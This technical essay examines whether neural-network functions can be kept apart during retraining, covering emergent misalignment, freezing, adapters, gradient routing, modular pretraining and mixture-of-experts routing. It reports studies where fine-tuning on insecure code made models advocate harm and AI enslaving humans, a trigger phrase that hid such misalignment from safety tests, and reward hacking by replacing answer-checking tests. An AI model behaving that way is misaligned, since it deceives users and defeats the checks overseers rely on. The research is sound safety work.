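A control experiment suggests that changing few weights was enough to protect mathematics, whichever weights they were. When the researchers picked the same number of weights at random, the mathematics score was also 67.6%, so that score may not show that they had found the right weights. Choosing the weights carefully did help learning, since the model with randomly chosen weights did worse on the other four tests.

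### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on one narrow task can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but some of its answers to open questions unrelated to programming also recommended harmful acts or argued that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave malicious advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

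Betley and colleagues ran two controls, and neither model changed in this way. One was fine-tuned on secure code. The other was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but the user in the training examples asked for it for a class on computer security. The flawed code alone therefore did not cause the broad change, and it mattered whether the examples showed an assistant deceiving its user or helping with a legitimate request.

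In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular phrase. After this training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when they included the phrase. A developer who reran the old safety tests, which lacked the phrase, would have missed the problem.

Follow-up work produced the effect with other kinds of data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports, and found broad misalignment even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find a direction inside affected models that was associated with toxic characters in the training text. The strength of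 this direction largely controlled the misaligned answers. Training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed most of the change.

This may happen because many kinds of answer depend on one shared feature, so training that strengthens the feature for code also strengthens it for the other kinds. The kerb feature in the running example could spread a change in the same way, because both heads use it.

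### Training that stays narrow

However, training does not always have broad effects. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, stated that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude had often changed its behaviour only in a narrow range of situations.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues compared kinds of training by testing older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave. Training on cases much like the test raised the test score, but separate audits showed no improvement. Training the model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas was less like the test but worked better, bringing misbehaviour on the test close to zero. Stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did documents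 about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

How far the effects of training spread may depend partly on what the examples have in common, which would explain both sets of results. Examples of deception in code and examples of careful moral advice can both share a general trait with behaviour elsewhere. Examples that closely resemble one test may teach little beyond that test. This explanation is plausible, but the results come from separate experiments on different models, and neither group tested it directly.

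Updating a model poses two problems for a safety engineer. A change meant for another function may also affect the safety function, and a repair to the safety function may not carry over to the situations that need it.

### Predicting the damage

If developers could predict which functions an update will disturb, they could retest only those. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested one possible predictor, the overlap between the parts of a model that two tasks use. They fine-tuned four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on tasks such as translation, question answering and judging whether a review is positive. For each task they identified the 400 most important connections between parts of the model. Across 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, training on the first task tended to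 reduce performance on the second more when the overlap was greater.

They then froze the shared parts and repeated the training. This recovered some of the lost performance, so changes to the shared parts cause some of the damage. The rest must come from elsewhere, such as parts their method did not rank among the most important.

The layers that changed most during fine-tuning were often not the ones that mattered most for the task, so the size of a change may not predict whether it does harm. Gradient cosines are also of limited use, because they describe only the next small step from the current weights, on the examples measured. Fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and the angle between the gradients can change along the way.

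Overlap can help developers decide where to look first. But a safety argument needs an upper limit on the damage to each function, and a correlation across task pairs doesn't provide one. Overlap between tasks also wouldn't have been an obvious warning in Betley's experiment, because the affected behaviour had no task in common with the training data. For now, developers have to repeat the safety tests after each update, though the trigger-phrase experiment shows how those tests can miss a change.

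### What freezing protects

Freezing works better than prediction, as long as it covers everything the safety function uses. Tesla's frozen backbone met that condition for every head the engineers were not retraining.

Freezing only the parts that seem important gives no such guarantee. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that fine-tuning could still undermine a model's safety training even when they froze the regions most critical for it. The invented network would fail in the same way if an update doubled v while the pedestrian head and the weights that compute u stayed frozen.

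Adding new weights to a frozen model can cause the same problem. Developers often fine-tune a language model by leaving all its original weights alone and training a small addition called an adapter. In the simplest kind, a layer that used to compute Wx now computes

Wx + u(v · x)

where u and v are two trained lists of numbers. Turner and colleagues produced broad misalignment with a single adapter of this kind. Every original weight was still in place, but the adapter's result went into the residual stream, where all later layers could use it. A new parking head is safer than an adapter because nothing leads from it back to the pedestrian score.

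Batch normalisation, a common step in neural networks, can also change a network's behaviour while its weights are frozen. It subtracts an average from each activation and divides by a measure of spread. During training, it uses the averages of the current batch of images and keeps a running record for later use. This record may keep updating after the weights are frozen. In early experiments with the radar and camera network, one output worked well in training but became much worse when the network switched to the recorded averages. Suppose the new garage images show so many people that the recorded average of u rises from 0 to 0.6. Ignoring the division, a pedestrian who used to give a reading of 1 now gives 0.4, and the car does not brake.

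Developers can check for this kind of leak without driving the car. They list every stored number on the path from the camera image to the pedestrian score, then compare the lists from before and after the update. If all the numbers and the calculation that uses them are identical, the score is the same for every possible image. If any number differs, the old braking tests are no longer enough to show how the updated model will brake.

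## Can training confine a function to chosen weights?

Freezing weights cannot separate functions that already share them. Developers could instead decide before training which weights each kind of data may change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general method for doing this, and several teams have since developed it for language models.

### Masking the gradient

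Gradient routing multiplies each gradient by a number called a mask, which depends on the training example. In its simplest form, the update becomes

new w = w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

The example updates the weight as usual if m is 1 and leaves it unchanged if m is 0. The mask applies only during training, so the network still uses every weight to compute its output.

Masking controls which data changes a weight, but not which functions use it. In the two-weight backbone from the previous section, the gradients are g_ped = (2, 1) and g_park = (−4, 2). Suppose only pedestrian images may change the first weight and only parking images the second. With a learning rate of 0.01, both weights fall by 0.02, and the pedestrian loss changes by 2 × (−0.02) + 1 × (−0.02) = −0.06. A third of that improvement comes from parking data, because the pedestrian function still uses the second weight. If the parking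 gradient for that weight had been −5, the weight would have risen by 0.05 and the pedestrian loss by 0.01.

Cloud and colleagues first tried the method on images of handwritten digits. Their network compressed each image into 32 numbers and rebuilt the image from them. Errors on digits 0 to 4 could flow back only through the first 16 numbers, and errors on 5 to 9 only through the last 16. They then trained another decoder to rebuild all ten digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It rebuilt 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The split also relied on a penalty that kept the 32 numbers small. Without such measures the digits do not separate, because a network trained only on 0 to 4 could also encode 5 to 9 with little error.

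A larger test, on a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, worked less well. Cloud and colleagues chose 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on virology papers by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, because the rest of the network had learned to depend on neurons that were always running. Some further training on web text repaired most of the damage to general performance. After the researchers then retrained the model on two virology examples, its loss was still 0.18 above the original on virology and 0.03 above it on web text.

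### Training with the removable part switched off

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this dependence by training the network part of the time without the weights they planned to delete. Their method, selective gradient masking, divides the weights into a small removable part and a large general part. It then treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Weights that run | Weights that change |
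|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic to remove | All | Removable only |
| Labelled as general | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developers set the removable weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues also changed where the mask is applied. Cloud's team masked the gradients of activations, which cuts off the error signal to earlier layers and disturbs their learning. Shilov's team computes all the gradients normally, then discards those of the weights that should not change.

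Under the rule in the unlabelled row, text on the unwanted topic changes the general weights, but the harm can be small. In a made-up example, developers want to remove Spanish, and the model's answer on Spanish text is g + r, where g comes from a general weight and r from a removable one. Both start at 0, and the right answer is 1. Labelled Spanish text changes only r, which has risen to 0.9 by the time an unlabelled Spanish sentence arrives. Both weights have the same gradient, so they split the remaining error of 0.1 equally, and g ends at 0.05 and r at 0.95. Deleting r then leaves an answer of 0.05. If the developers had instead filtered out the labelled Spanish text but missed this sentence, g would have learned the whole answer and reached 1.

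A region that has learned a feature from labelled examples also uses it on related unlabelled ones. The feature already reduces the error on those examples, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn it. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

Absorption can also pull in more than the developers intended. Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single position in the residual stream. After training, "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" were among the words most closely aligned with that position, though the researchers had not routed them. In the running example, a parking module could absorb the kerb feature in the same way, and braking would then depend on a module the parking team considers its own.

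Absorption works only if the removable module is running when the network trains on an unlabelled example. *Selective modularity* (2025), a research agenda from the gradient routing team, points out that if a gate switches the module off at that moment, the rest of the network learns the topic itself. Absorption is therefore a useful kind of interference, in which the module's output changes what the general weights learn. Developers who want the two parts never to affect each other have to give up absorption and rely on complete labels.

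### Measuring what leaks

Shilov and colleagues measured how much of the unwanted topic still reached the general weights. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They also trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve from the amount of Spanish seen to the loss on Spanish text. After deleting the removable weights, they looked up the remaining model's Spanish loss on this curve. Leakage is then

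leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. The model's general weights ended up as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was about 0.007. A data filter that misses the same text has a leakage of 1 by definition. Leakage in the trained models stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

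Low leakage means that the general weights learned little Spanish, but Spanish text may still have changed them in other ways. Shilov and colleagues also switched off the masks in a trained model and measured the gradients relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text produced much larger gradients than English text in the removable weights, as absorption predicts, but the two languages produced gradients of similar size in the general weights. A safety engineer who had tested the English function would want to know how any such changes affected it, which leakage does not measure.

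### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each block, the removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. They compared the method with a weak filter, which left out only articles classified as biology, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment.

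They converted each model's loss into a compute penalty. A 38% penalty means that an ordinary model reaches the same loss with 38% less compute than its full training run. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
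| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |

The filters have negative penalties on other topics because the computation they saved was used to train on more text about those topics. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter but lowered general training efficiency by about 5%. Related subjects (middle column) lost far more than unrelated ones. This is less encouraging for isolation, because functions that share a car's camera image are also closely related.

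The removal was more than superficial, because the masked model was slow to relearn biology. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on biology and counted the steps until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. A model from which they had removed biology after training, with a method called RMU, needed 50 steps. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350, and the weakly filtered model needed 325. The masked model's slightly worse general performance might partly explain why it relearned slowly. When the researchers compared it with filtered models that were trained less, so that general performance was equal, it relearned about as slowly as the weakly filtered one.

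### Modules that developers can switch on and off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach from one removable part to several. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), is meant to let a developer give virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else. Each layer block has a large core, which always runs, and one small module for each sensitive topic. The block computes

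h_out = Σ m_i · E_i(h_in)

Here h_in is the block's input, E_1 is the core and the other E_i are the modules. Each m_i is 1 if E_i is on and 0 if it is off, and m_1 is always 1. Labels on the training data determine which modules run, whereas a mixture of experts uses a learned router instead.

Two probabilities control the separation during training. On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. Training always updates the module, but it updates the core and the other shared weights only with probability p_as. On general text, training updates the core and, with probability p_cr, also turns on and updates a randomly chosen module. A low p_as keeps sensitive knowledge out of the core. A higher p_cr trains the core to work with modules turned on.

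Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. They find the training step at which an ordinary model reached the tested model's final loss, then divide that step number by the total number of steps in the ordinary model's run. A ratio of 1 means the two models have the same final loss. Small differences in loss can produce large differences in this ratio. If loss is proportional to steps^(−0.1), for example, a final loss 1% above the ordinary model's gives a ratio of 1.01^(−10), or about 0.91.

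The smallest test used a model with 26 million parameters and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. GRAM scored 0.95 on those topics when their modules were on and 0.77 when they were off. Separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96 on topics kept in the data and 0.78 on topics filtered out. The scores for missing topics are high because a model can predict much of any children's story from general language alone.

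The next test used models with 800 million parameters and four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One GRAM model roughly matched five filtered models, each trained on a different selection of subjects, using about a fifth of the training computation. It also resisted relearning about as well as they did.

This pattern held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those without virology fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size. In a companion post, Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on the virology it was allowed to keep, which they attribute to a change in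 how their code added up gradients from several small batches.

GRAM had its clearest advantage when half the training data had no labels. GRAM trained all its modules on the unlabelled text. Filtering treated that text as general, so the whole model learned the sensitive subjects from it. At 400 million parameters, GRAM with all modules off scored 0.60 on the sensitive subjects, where lower is better, and filtering scored 0.85. GRAM's general score was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. However, the researchers removed labels at random, while a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text. They list that case as an open question.

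The modules also worked in combination. The virology score was the same with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, although the model had never trained with all four on. Because each module can be on or off, four modules give 16 versions of one model. Roland and colleagues cannot yet clearly explain why this works.

They also note that some subjects may overlap so much with general knowledge that no method can separate them. The team has not tested how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, affects the separation. They measured only how well the models predict text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models.

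### Adapters and shared pools of neurons

A simpler way to get removable modules is to train the core on general text, freeze it and then train an adapter for each subject. In Roland's experiments with complete labels, this did about as well as GRAM on the four specialised subjects, but its general score on the children's stories was lower, at 0.84 compared with GRAM's 0.94. The adapters also combined less well than GRAM's modules, getting worse on every subject when all of them were on.

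Freezing the core's own weights meets the training-time condition from the second section for those weights, which GRAM with its usual settings does not. But turning on the adapter still changes the output, as it does with any adapter.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined the frozen core with gradient routing in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained language models by trial and error on tasks where cheating could earn the reward, for example by replacing the test that checked the model's answer. They attached two adapters to a frozen base model, one to keep and one to delete. Training on answers that a monitor flagged as cheating changed only the removable adapter, while training on other answers changed both. They also trained the kept adapter alone on a separate task.

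In a model with 8 billion parameters, cheating nearly disappeared once the researchers deleted the removable adapter. A model trained with the same setup but without routing still cheated in about 22% of its answers after the deletion. A variant of the method that learned from recorded examples also worked in a model with 32 billion parameters. These results extend the evidence from knowledge to behaviour, and to larger models than Roland's team tested.

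Even here, the flagged answers still affect how the kept adapter develops. The model writes its practice answers with both adapters on, so the removable adapter influences the examples the kept one learns from. The training program also scales each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, and the estimate for the kept adapter includes flagged answers. These links do no harm if the aim is to delete cheating, but an engineer would have to remove both links to claim that one adapter's training could not affect the other.

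In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters without gradient masks. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons that always ran, plus a pool of 8,000 others. For each of about six million Wikipedia articles, a random-number generator seeded with the article's title picked 100 neurons from the pool. Training on the article updated those 100 neurons and the backbone.

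When a fact appeared in only one article, the model tended to store it in that article's pool neurons. The backbone also receives the gradient for such a fact, but every other article keeps changing the backbone's weights, while each pool neuron runs for only about one article in 80. The pool neurons therefore learn the fact sooner, leaving the backbone little error to correct. Switching off an article's neurons removed most facts found only in that article and kept facts that other articles also contained. The result closely matched that of a model trained without the article.

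Ghosal and colleagues got a similar result with the Harry Potter books. With the books' neurons turned off, their model relearned the text no faster than a model that had never seen it. By contrast, fine-tuning took fewer than ten steps to reverse a removal done after training. When the researchers made different sources share more of the pool, slightly more source-specific knowledge leaked into the backbone.

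Developers can remove an article's contribution almost as if the model had never read it, but this does not protect the contribution from later training on other articles. Each pool neuron serves about 75,000 articles on average, and training on any of them can change it. Training on any article also changes the backbone.

### How isolated are these modules?

These methods answer Salay and colleagues' objection that retraining can move a function. With routing, developers choose the location before training and can choose the same one when they retrain. The deletion and relearning tests are good evidence that most of the targeted knowledge is in the chosen location.

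In the first section's terms, the functions are located and largely removable, but the usual settings don't leave them undisturbed during training. In the test with 800 million parameters, p_as was 0.5, so about half of the virology batches also changed the core. The researchers allow this because it helps the core. When they raised p_as from 0 to 1 on the children's stories, the core score rose from 0.90 to 0.97, but the score on topics with their module turned off also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89.

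Setting p_as to 0 does not fully separate the training either. If p_cr is above zero, modules sometimes run while the core learns from general text. A module that has learned from virology then changes the core's errors, and therefore its gradients. Selective gradient masking allows the same indirect influence. In the Wikipedia test, 90% of the non-biology text counted as unlabelled, so the biology weights were running during most of the general training. To remove this influence in GRAM, developers would have to set both probabilities to 0 and avoid sharing anything else between the parts during training, such as a limit on total gradient length. Roland and colleagues varied one probability at a time and kept the other above zero.

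At run time, each active module writes to the residual stream, and rescaling the stream can let one module change the values written by others, even if it writes in its own direction. Suppose the stream holds a pedestrian value of 3 and another value of 4, and the next layer divides everything by the stream's length, which is 5. The pedestrian value becomes 0.6. If a parking module adds 12 in a third direction, the length becomes √(3² + 4² + 12²) = 13, and the pedestrian value becomes 0.23, which is below a braking threshold of 0.5, so the car would not stop.

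Training the core with modules on can reduce such effects, but it also lets the modules influence what the core learns. With p_cr at 0, Roland's core scored 0.98 on general stories when all modules were off and 0.87 when one was on. With p_cr between 0.4 and 0.8, it scored about 0.93 either way. With p_cr at 1, the core had come to rely on the modules, and its score without them fell to 0.79. A core trained without the modules is therefore the most independent of them, but also the most easily disturbed by them.

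The best evidence of low run-time interference comes from another test of the 800-million-parameter model. Roland and colleagues multiplied one module's output by a factor that they gradually raised from 0 to 1. The score on the module's subject rose steadily, while the core's score stayed at about 1. Frozen-core adapters gave the same result. It is reasonable to conclude that these modules seldom disturb general text.

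That conclusion holds only on average. A rise in average loss per token from 2.00 to 2.02 could mean that every token became slightly harder to predict. It could also mean that one token in 500 gained 10 in loss, which makes the right answer about 22,000 times less likely, while the rest stayed the same. In a braking function, such a rare, large error could be a failure to detect a pedestrian. The test also stopped at t = 1, the strength at which the modules were trained. A module might do harm only beyond its normal range, like the parking signal in the invented network.

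### Protecting a module instead of removing it

These experiments put an unwanted or restricted function in a module and test what the model can still do without that module. A safety engineer needs the reverse experiment, which keeps the critical function, alters everything else and measures whether the critical output changes.

In the running example, the developers would do better to put braking in the core and parking in a module. A braking module would still read the core's features, so any parking data that changed the core would also change the braking module's input. With braking in the core and p_as and p_cr both at 0, parking images would have no direct or indirect influence on the core's weights. To rule out run-time interference as well, the car could process each image twice, with the parking module off for braking and on for parking, but the second pass would use much of the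 computation that sharing was meant to save.

If the car runs the network only once, the developers would have to make tests like these:

| What they change | What they compare | Result that would support isolation |
|---|---|---|
| The parking data, with the same pedestrian data and random choices | Every stored number that the core uses | No difference |
| The parking module, from off to on | The pedestrian score for each image | No change, or one within a proven limit |
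| The module's weights, to random or very large values | The pedestrian score for each image | No change, or one within a proven limit |
| The image, in a search for the one where the module does most harm | The largest change in the pedestrian score | A change too small to prevent braking |

None of these gradient routing studies included such an experiment. Roland's comparisons of the core with modules on and off come closest to the second row, but they report average scores rather than the change for each input. *Selective modularity* suggests something similar to the first row. Researchers would find the region of a model that handles reasoning about humans, then prevent training on mathematics problems from changing it. The agenda reports no results for this idea.

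The agenda also discusses safety cases, mainly as a use for removal, where developers would argue that a model cannot cause a certain harm because it lacks the necessary ability. That argument can hold despite a small leak, since a model that retains a little knowledge of virology may still be useless to an attacker. For braking, developers would have to show that the ability is always present, and a disturbance in one image out of 10,000 could invalidate their argument.

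Confinement could also weaken the function it is meant to protect. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model was poor at biology before they deleted anything, with a compute penalty of 85%, because only a few weights had been free to learn from biology text. When they enlarged the removable part and let biology text change some shared weights as well, the penalty fell to 30%, but more biology knowledge remained after deletion. Confining pedestrian detection as strictly might produce a module that parking data cannot change but that misses more pedestrians than the shared network did.

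## Does sparse structure or routing keep functions apart?

Gradient routing controls which weights each kind of data can change, but the core of the network still runs on every input. A mixture of experts leaves most of its weights idle on any one input. If the weights used for parking were idle while the network detected pedestrians, they could not interfere with braking. But the router that selects the idle weights is itself trained, and much of the network always runs.

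### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A transformer block has two steps. Attention moves information between tokens, which are pieces of text in a language model and small patches of the picture in an image model. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many parallel ones, called experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, set out the usual calculation for a token with activations x:

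1. The router multiplies x by a trained matrix, which gives a score r_i for each expert.
2. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: p_i = e^(r_i) / Σ e^(r_j).
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the largest weights and skips the others.
4. Each selected expert computes its own result E_i(x), and the layer outputs the weighted sum Σ p_i · E_i(x).

Their own model has 128 experts per layer and activates 8 for each token, so it uses only about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters per token. One of the 128 is a shared expert that runs on every token.

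Without further measures, the router tends to send nearly everything to a few experts, and the rest learn little. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing loss:

L_balance = n · Σ f_i · P_i

Here n is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and P_i is the average weight the router gives it. With two equally used experts, the loss is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1. If one expert's share and average weight are both 0.9, the loss is 2 × (0.81 + 0.01) = 1.64, so training pushes the router to spread tokens more evenly.

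During training, the balancing loss can cause changes meant for one function to affect another. For example, the parking team might add many garage images whose patches overload the expert that handles pedestrians. The loss then pushes the router to send some of that expert's patches elsewhere, possibly including pedestrian patches.

### When a small change picks another expert

Suppose a layer in the running example has four experts and k = 1. Expert 1 has learned to detect pedestrians. On a patch that shows a pedestrian, it computes a pedestrian value of 2, and the other experts compute 0. The patch also shows a free parking space, which expert 2 specialises in. The router gives experts 3 and 4 a score of 0. The car brakes if the layer's output exceeds 0.5.

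| | Score of expert 1 | Score of expert 2 | Expert that runs | Output for "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1 | 0.44 × 2 = 0.89 |
| After a small change | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2 | 0.45 × 0 = 0 |

A change of 0.04 in one score stops the car from braking. If all four experts had run, the same change would have lowered the output only from 0.89 to 0.87. The effect is larger here because the layer discards every expert except the highest-scoring one in step 3.

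Most real layers use several experts at once, so a small change usually swaps only one of them. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) examined three models that process both images and text, and the top expert averaged no more than half the weight in any of them. The weights were more even for image patches than for text. A swap would therefore have less effect than in the example, but close scores also make swaps more likely.

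The 0.04 could come from anything that writes to the residual stream. The router is a linear map, so each expert's score is a dot product w_i · x, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) stress in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They gave the model gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about programming. In the first layer, the router sent the word to largely the same experts both times, but the overlap shrank in later layers because the surrounding text had changed which weights processed the word.

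The same linearity lets an engineer calculate a safety margin. If expert 1 leads expert 2 by m, a disturbance δ in the stream reverses their order only if (w_2 − w_1) · δ exceeds m, which requires δ to be longer than m / ‖w_2 − w_1‖. In the example m is 0.02, so if w_2 − w_1 has length 2, a disturbance shorter than 0.01 cannot change the choice. The margin may be smallest on unusual inputs. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the tokens in a text, the router's largest weight fell, which suggests smaller gaps between the experts' scores.

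### What the experts still share

Only the feed-forward networks are divided into experts. All tokens still pass through the same embedding table (which turns tokens into lists of numbers), attention layers and router. Every expert also writes to the same residual stream. If a parking expert processes the patch next to a pedestrian, attention in the next layer can carry the expert's output into the pedestrian's patch.

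An expert also rarely goes unused for a whole input. With 8 of 128 experts active per token, the chance that a given expert does not process a given token is 15/16. If routing were even and independent across tokens, the chance that it processes none of 100 tokens would be (15/16)^100, or about 0.16%. Real routing is neither even nor independent, but Wang, Bhagia and Min also report that most or all experts in ordinary models run at some point during a task.

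Some designs set a capacity limit, the maximum number of tokens an expert accepts from one batch. The limit spreads work evenly across the hardware, but it also lets unrelated inputs affect each other. Suppose the car processes patches from the front camera and the parking camera in one batch, and expert 1 accepts two patches. If two parking patches fill both places, a pedestrian patch that needs expert 1 skips it and continues with the stream unchanged. The pedestrian score for the same front-camera image then depends on what the parking camera sees. This interference changes the model's output, whereas interference through a shared cache delays a program.

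Designers can remove the limit or reserve places for each camera. But without a limit, many parking patches may queue for the same expert and delay the pedestrian result. This kind of timing interference does not occur in an ordinary dense network.

### What experts specialise in

Routing would isolate functions more easily if each expert served only one function. Salomone and colleagues tested Command A+ and found that only one of six groups of experts was a robust module, which suggests that such specialization is uncommon. Other studies disagree about what experts do, partly because they examine different units.

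In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predict when the router selects each expert, and sorted these features into about 50 topics. Each expert's 20 features fell under 11.3 topics on average in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, a smaller model. An expert with a single speciality would have features under only one topic, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. Experts are therefore somewhat specialised, but each also handles many unrelated topics.

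Lasy and colleagues suggest that having unrelated topics share an expert helps the model for the same reason superposition does, because the topics seldom appear together and so rarely interfere. Load balancing may add to the effect, since a small training batch contains few topics and the balancing loss spreads each topic's tokens over all the experts. This is discouraging for a car, because pedestrians and parking spaces do appear together and could interfere with each other if they shared an expert.

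Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, reach a more favourable view. They tested how well a single neuron could identify each of 58 concepts in 12 models. The best neurons in experts did better than those in dense networks, especially in models that activate a small share of their experts. The experts often had narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in mathematical typesetting. When Herbst and colleagues tested 30 experts on texts written to match other experts' jobs, the router left the tested experts out in 80% of cases but still ran them in the other 20%. The neuron test looked for the best neuron for each concept, so it does not show that an expert contains nothing else. Herbst and colleagues expect some superposition to remain.

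Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They ranked individual neurons by how much each adds to the layer's output, counting the router's weight, and took the top 6.25% for subjects such as medicine, mathematics and code. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58–74% of these neurons. Samples on different subjects shared 15–24%, still well above the 6.25% expected by chance. Neurons specific to one subject were concentrated in 13–23% of the experts, but those experts served other subjects too, so protecting or removing whole experts will not separate one subject from the others.

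The amount of specialisation varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model favoured either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. *MoE Lens* (2026) found that there was some specialisation by subject, but that the model relied mainly on a small set of experts. Several studies have linked refusals of harmful requests to a small share of a model's experts.

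Salay objects that retraining can move a function, and a result from Zhou and colleagues bears on this. During the main training run, the importance of individual neurons kept changing even while the ranking of whole experts looked stable. The correlation between neuron rankings in successive saved versions was 0.84–0.94 during that run and above 0.99 during the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A map of the important neurons may therefore stay fairly accurate after a late update. But a stable ranking does not limit how much any neuron's output changes. The invented network failed when v doubled, even though the order of u and v stayed the same.

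### Giving each domain its own expert

Developers can also choose what each expert specialises in. DEMix, an early design by Gururangan and colleagues, gave each domain of text its own expert. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) wanted organisations to contribute experts without sharing their texts, and they object in *FlexOlmo* that DEMix and similar methods need joint training on everyone's data.

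In FlexOlmo, every data owner starts from the same public model and builds a network with two experts, a frozen copy of the public expert and a copy to train. The attention layers also stay frozen, so training on the owner's data changes only the new expert and its row in the router's matrix. To merge the networks, the developers put all the experts side by side and stack their router rows. Each expert's weights then depend only on the public data and its owner's data, so those weights satisfy the training-time condition.

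The merged model, with one public expert and seven others, scored 52.4 on average, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Removing the news expert lowered the score for writing news but barely affected unrelated tasks.

Each added expert is trained alongside only the public expert, but at run time the router chooses among all the experts for each token. In the merged model, the router still tended to pick the expert that matched the text, and it often picked the public one too. Shi and colleagues slightly lower the router's scores for all the added experts to reduce bad choices. They also offer an optional step that retrains only the router. In the eight-expert model, this step raised the score on a group of text-generation tasks from 53.2 to 59.8 but lowered the mathematics score from 52.1 to 48.5. The mathematics expert's weights did not change, so a team would have needed to retest the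 model to detect the loss.

The experts also share many parameters. The full model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for a token when four of the eight experts run. The four idle experts therefore account for about 17 billion. The four running experts are the same size, which leaves about 3 billion parameters that every token uses.

### A separate expert for refusals

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, come closest to isolating a safety function in an expert. They began with a finished assistant and trained separate experts for mathematics, code, using software tools, and safety, which here means refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. These are the scores as they added one expert after another:

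| Model | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| With mathematics expert | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| With code expert as well | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| With tool-use expert as well | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| With safety expert as well | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Each expert mainly improves scores in its own domain, and Morrison and colleagues conclude that the experts do not interfere with one another. But the safety score had already risen by more than 23 points before the safety expert was added, so refusal came partly from the other experts' training. Much of this gain was probably due to general instruction data, which the developers mixed into every expert's training. A mathematics expert scored 43.2 on safety without that data and 72.7 with it.

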